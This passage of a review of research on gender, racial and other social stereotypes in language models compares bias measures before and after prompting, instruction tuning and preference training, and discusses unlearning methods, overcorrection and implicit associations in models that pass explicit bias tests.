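Steed and colleagues found that debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning made little difference to the resulting classifiers, since the fine-tuning data could reintroduce the bias. Findings about fine-tuned classifiers may not apply to chatbots, because users usually just write a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. But the chatbot's developers have already changed its weights through instruction tuning and preference training, which rewards the answers that people prefer. This training could remove stereotypes or only make them less visible.

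### The same measure before and after a prompt

Sivakumar and colleagues studied prompting in *Bias after Prompting*. They tested four instruction-tuned open models on WinoBias: Llama 3 with 8 and with 70 billion parameters, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used the same measure before and after prompting, to avoid the mismatch that may have weakened earlier correlations. The selection bias of an occupation $o$ is

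$$b_o = \Pr(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - \Pr(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun}).$$

If a model picks "nurse" in 20% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 70% of those with a female one, its selection bias for "nurse" is −50 percentage points. The model's average selection bias is the mean of the absolute values of these biases across 40 occupations.

The researchers first measured bias without asking a question, by having the model continue a text and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two occupations in the sentence. They then asked the same model a multiple-choice question about the sentence, either alone or after three worked examples. The correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in all four models.

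Sivakumar and colleagues say they have shown a correlation, not a cause. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because they tested the same weights twice on the same sentences. It shows that a model keeps its stereotypes when it is asked a question instead of being given text to continue, but not that the stereotypes came from pre-training, since all four models had already been instruction-tuned.

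The results for other groups are weaker. On questions from the BBQ test, Llama 3 8B's correlations when prompted without worked examples were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. Each figure comes from a few groups and five repetitions. Age had only two groups, old and not old, and a straight line always fits two points, so the 0.98 is weak evidence.

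### Direction and size

The correlation can be perfect even if every bias halves, and something close to this happened in Llama 3 70B. Its average selection bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked a question, while the correlation was 0.94. The average fell from 38.4% to 17.1% for sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either person, and from 5.6% to 2.7% for sentences in which it could refer to only one. So the model kept largely the same pattern of stereotypes but relied on it less than half as much. In Falcon, the average barely fell, from 29.5% to 28.2%. The paper prints identical results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral in this condition, so at least one set must be a mistake, and we can't use either to judge whether the reduction is typical.

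The worked examples in a prompt also affect the size of the bias. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 30.6% with 100 examples that followed the stereotypes and 18.3% with 100 in a balanced mix, which is a little like data augmentation inside the prompt. The lowest value, 15.1%, came from examples that contradicted the stereotypes and concentrated on the occupations with the most bias. The correlation never dropped below 0.90. However, longer prompts reduced accuracy on the clear sentences, from 96.7% with 20 balanced examples to 83.1% with 100.

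### Prompts meant to remove bias

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts meant to reduce bias. The simplest was an instruction to avoid it. In another method, they asked the question with neutral placeholders, then again with the real occupations. In a third, they began the prompt with statements that reversed the stereotypes for the two occupations, for example that all (or most) drummers are women. The table gives the average selection bias, with the correlation in brackets.

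| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to reduce bias | 28.9% (0.98) | 9.9% (0.94) | 28.2% (0.97) |
| Request to avoid bias | 25.8% (0.96) | 11.8% (0.94) | 29.7% (0.98) |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.7% (0.69) | 6.0% (0.88) | 18.0% (0.93) |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 18.1% (−0.62) | 29.0% (−0.80) | 15.5% (0.87) |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 9.3% (−0.47) | 18.1% (−0.74) | 12.3% (0.58) |

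For Llama 3 8B, the first row is an average over prompts that began with an irrelevant statement, such as "all people are alive".

Asking the models to be fair had almost no effect and made two of the three slightly worse. Placeholders worked best overall, though they lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the clear sentences from about 95% to 90%. The reversed stereotypes tripled the size of Llama 3 70B's bias and reversed its direction. The model's accuracy on clear sentences that fit a stereotype fell from 99.0% to 83.3%. The paper measures transfer by the absolute value of the correlation, so it still counts this model's correlation of −0.80 as strong transfer.

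Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, but their results are mixed. Llama 3 70B scored much higher than the 8B version on a reasoning test, yet with placeholders in the prompt, its correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the smaller model.

Changing the model itself reduced bias modestly. Mistral has 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. When the researchers replaced the output of the ten most biased heads with its average, selection bias fell from 34% to 27%, and accuracy rose.

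### From base model to chatbot

Sivakumar and colleagues compared the base (pre-trained only) and instruction-tuned versions of two of the models, Mistral and Falcon. Average selection bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral after instruction tuning, and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. The correlations between the two versions across occupations were 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, so instruction tuning barely changed which occupations the models linked to which gender.

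In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at four stages: the base model, instruction tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They prompted each version to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender, then used another model to classify the worker's gender in each story.

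Later training made female characters more common overall but did not remove occupational stereotypes. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the last stage. If a base model wrote about women half the time, the model from the last stage would do so about 76% of the time. Differences between occupations remained very large. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for secretaries and only 0.006 times as high for carpenters.

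A model that writes about women more often is not necessarily less biased. For nearly all of the 84 occupations considered, the base model already wrote about women more often than US labour statistics would suggest, and each later stage widened the gap for most of the 15 occupations. The instruction-tuning text doesn't explain the increase, because it contains only 7.7% more female words than male ones and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men.

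Part of the jump after the base model may come from a difference in prompts. A base model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the beginning of a description to continue and gave the later versions an instruction. The later versions all received the same instruction, but the confidence intervals for their odds overlap, so the steady rise from 2.31 to 3.14 is uncertain.

These comparisons use existing models. A stronger test would change the pre-training text, give the model the usual instruction and preference training, and then measure the chatbot's bias. The pronoun experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues covers only the first step, because they measured bias in the pre-trained model. Cost is one obstacle to the full test, and it is why *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of the origins of cognitive biases in language models, is limited to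 fine-tuning.

### Unlearning a stereotype

Developers can also remove stereotypes with further training. Liu and colleagues call their method BiasUnlearn. It trains a small set of additional weights on pairs of sentences from StereoSet, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. Let $r$ be the probability that the model gives a stereotypical sentence, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

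$$L = 0.4 \cdot \frac{2}{\beta}\,\overline{\ln(1 + r^{\beta})} + 0.4\,L_{\text{retain}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{KL}},$$

where the bar marks an average over stereotypical sentences and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, the logarithmic part (including the factor of 2) is 1.39 at the start, 0.81 once the probability has halved and 0.19 once it is a tenth of the original. The benefit of forgetting more therefore shrinks towards zero. Simply maximising the model's error on stereotypical sentences would have no such limit and can ruin the model.

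$L_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the anti-stereotypical sentences, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated text. Forgetting stereotypes and learning anti-stereotypes both move the model away from stereotypes, so the training can overshoot. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues mix some anti-stereotypical sentences into the set to be forgotten, and they swap the two sets for any kind of bias whose stereotype score drops below 50.

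Both precautions affected the stereotype score of GPT-2 Large. After 1,000 steps, the score was 53.7 with the full method, 44.7 without the anti-stereotypical sentences in the set to be forgotten, and 43.1 without the penalty for unrelated text.

Weights trained on the base models and transferred to the instruction-tuned versions reduced bias almost as much as training those versions directly. In Llama 3 8B, the gender score fell from 68.2 to 51.6 with transferred weights and to 49.1 with direct training. In Mistral, it fell from 72.2 to 57.3 with transferred weights and to 53.1 with direct training. Scores on a conversation test stayed about the same. A company with several chatbots built on one base model could train the weights once but would still have to check each chatbot.

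These scores come from StereoSet, which also supplied the training sentences, so a test with multi-turn conversations is more informative. In that test, Liu and colleagues measured how often the instruction-tuned Llama's answers were biased, excluding refusals. With direct training, the share fell from 68% to 45% for gender, from 56% to 32% for race and from 58% to 28% for religion. The method therefore changed the model's behaviour outside its training format, though many biased answers remained.

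### Overcorrection

Liu and colleagues compared their method with a baseline they call counterfactual data augmentation. The table gives the base models' gender scores, where 50 is balanced.

| | Original | "Augmentation" | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, StereoSet | 69.8 | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| Mistral 7B, CrowS-Pairs | 63.0 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, StereoSet | 75.3 | 69.1 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, CrowS-Pairs | 60.3 | 40.1 | 49.6 |

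On StereoSet, the baseline nearly balanced Mistral but left most of Llama's bias in place. On CrowS-Pairs, it moved Llama's score from 60.3 to 40.1, which is about as far from the balanced score of 50 as before, but in the opposite direction. Llama's StereoSet score is therefore a reason to train it for longer, even though its CrowS-Pairs score suggests that the training had already gone too far. The two scores may come from different versions of the model, because Liu and colleagues chose separate stopping points for the two tests.

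Unlike the augmentation that Lu and colleagues proposed, the baseline trains only on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences, so nothing in the training keeps the model from going past balance. Another of Liu's experiments supports this explanation. Llama rarely scored below 50 when trained on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. With a form of preference training that always favoured the anti-stereotypical sentence, its score kept falling, and training had to be stopped at the right moment.

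BiasEdit, which edits a model's weights, has the same problem. It moved Llama's score for professions from 68.4 to 40.3 and lowered its language modelling score by 26 points. A model's stereotypes can also be stronger for one group than another, so the same amount of training may be too little for the first group and too much for the second.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

Preference training teaches a chatbot to reject openly prejudiced statements. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) asked whether prejudiced associations remained after this training. GPT-4 had done very well on explicit bias tests. For example, it answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions.

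Their word association test gives a model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a mixed list of words about careers and weddings. The model writes one of the names after each word. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben plus the share of wedding words paired with Julia, minus 1, so a balanced answer scores 0. If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven wedding words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.57.

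Bai and colleagues tested eight models with preference training, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found stereotypical associations on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4, for example, once paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". They also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive position and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive position. The models' decisions were less biased than their associations. This task requires the model to treat the two people differently, but the experiment with Chilean surnames scored candidates separately and found strong associations with hardly any effect on decisions.

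*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) similarly reports that models showed no bias about transgender people when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

Preference training may strengthen some associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with a version that had further training. When asked directly about stereotypes of black people, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the later version 8.1%. But in word associations, where 50% is neutral, bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

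The second result depends on whether "black" refers to a colour or a race. When Sun and colleagues stated that the words were colours, the later version's bias was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they used names that suggest a person's race instead, it was 38.5%, a bias in the other direction. The model's internal vectors also indicated that it treated "black" and "white" as colours in the ambiguous task. Much of the increase may therefore be an association with the colour rather than with people. Sun and colleagues see this colour reading as the problem, because a model that doesn't recognise a reference to race won't apply what it learned about avoiding racism.

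Their remedy is nearly the opposite of concept erasure. They took the vectors for "black" and "white" from a text clearly about race and inserted them while the smaller Llama 3 8B did the word association task. Bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Adding information about a group can thus reduce measured bias, at least when the model has learned to respond to that information.

### Does preference training hide bias or remove it?

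Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this by training Llama 3 8B themselves. They used three kinds of preference training with data meant to make a model helpful and harmless. To measure hidden bias, they gave the model tweets in African American English and the same tweets in standard English, and compared the probabilities of traits in a phrase like "He is ___". For a trait $t$, the score is the average of

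$$\ln \frac{\Pr(t \mid \text{African American English})}{\Pr(t \mid \text{standard English})}.$$

A score of 0.1 means that the trait is about 10% more probable after the tweet in African American English. None of the three methods changed the overall pattern of these scores much. Associations with explicit words for racial groups changed more easily. Instruction tuning before the preference training made both kinds of association harder to change.

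The experiment shows that general harmlessness training doesn't reliably correct associations with a dialect, but it doesn't rule out that some form of preference training could. Barnhart and colleagues also translated the training data into African American English, but this did not reward the model for treating the two dialects alike.

Other results suggest that later training removes some bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases like "We are". Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with instruction or preference training produced completions with these biases.

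Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, found that whether bias persists after instruction tuning depends on the group and the test. They asked people and eleven models to judge imaginary job applicants, tenants and others whose descriptions differed in several ways at once. People rated transgender tenants lower than other tenants, while most instruction-tuned models rated transgender women higher than cisgender men. Yet the same models gave stereotypical answers to ambiguous BBQ questions, especially about age. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B had a bias score of 32.1 for age and 1.4 for gender identity.

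Weeber and colleagues suspect that words like "trans" trigger favourable answers that the models learned in later training, but they didn't train any models to check this. They also write that instruction tuning reduced bias on BBQ, but their figures show this only for the Qwen models. The overall score for ambiguous questions rose from 2.2 to 11.9 in Mistral 7B and from 2.3 to 8.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The base models' low scores may not indicate low bias, because these models often failed to give a valid answer, and a model that picks answers at random has no consistent stereotype.

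Reasoning before answering can also reduce implicit bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated Bai's word association test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 of the stereotypes.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
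| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Claude's result is clearer because the model was the same in both conditions. Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause", so reasoning didn't simply weaken all associations. Reasoning may have let the model recognise a stereotype and apply its later training, which would also explain why it helped in some model families and not in others. Either way, the association remains in the weights and could still affect answers given without reasoning.
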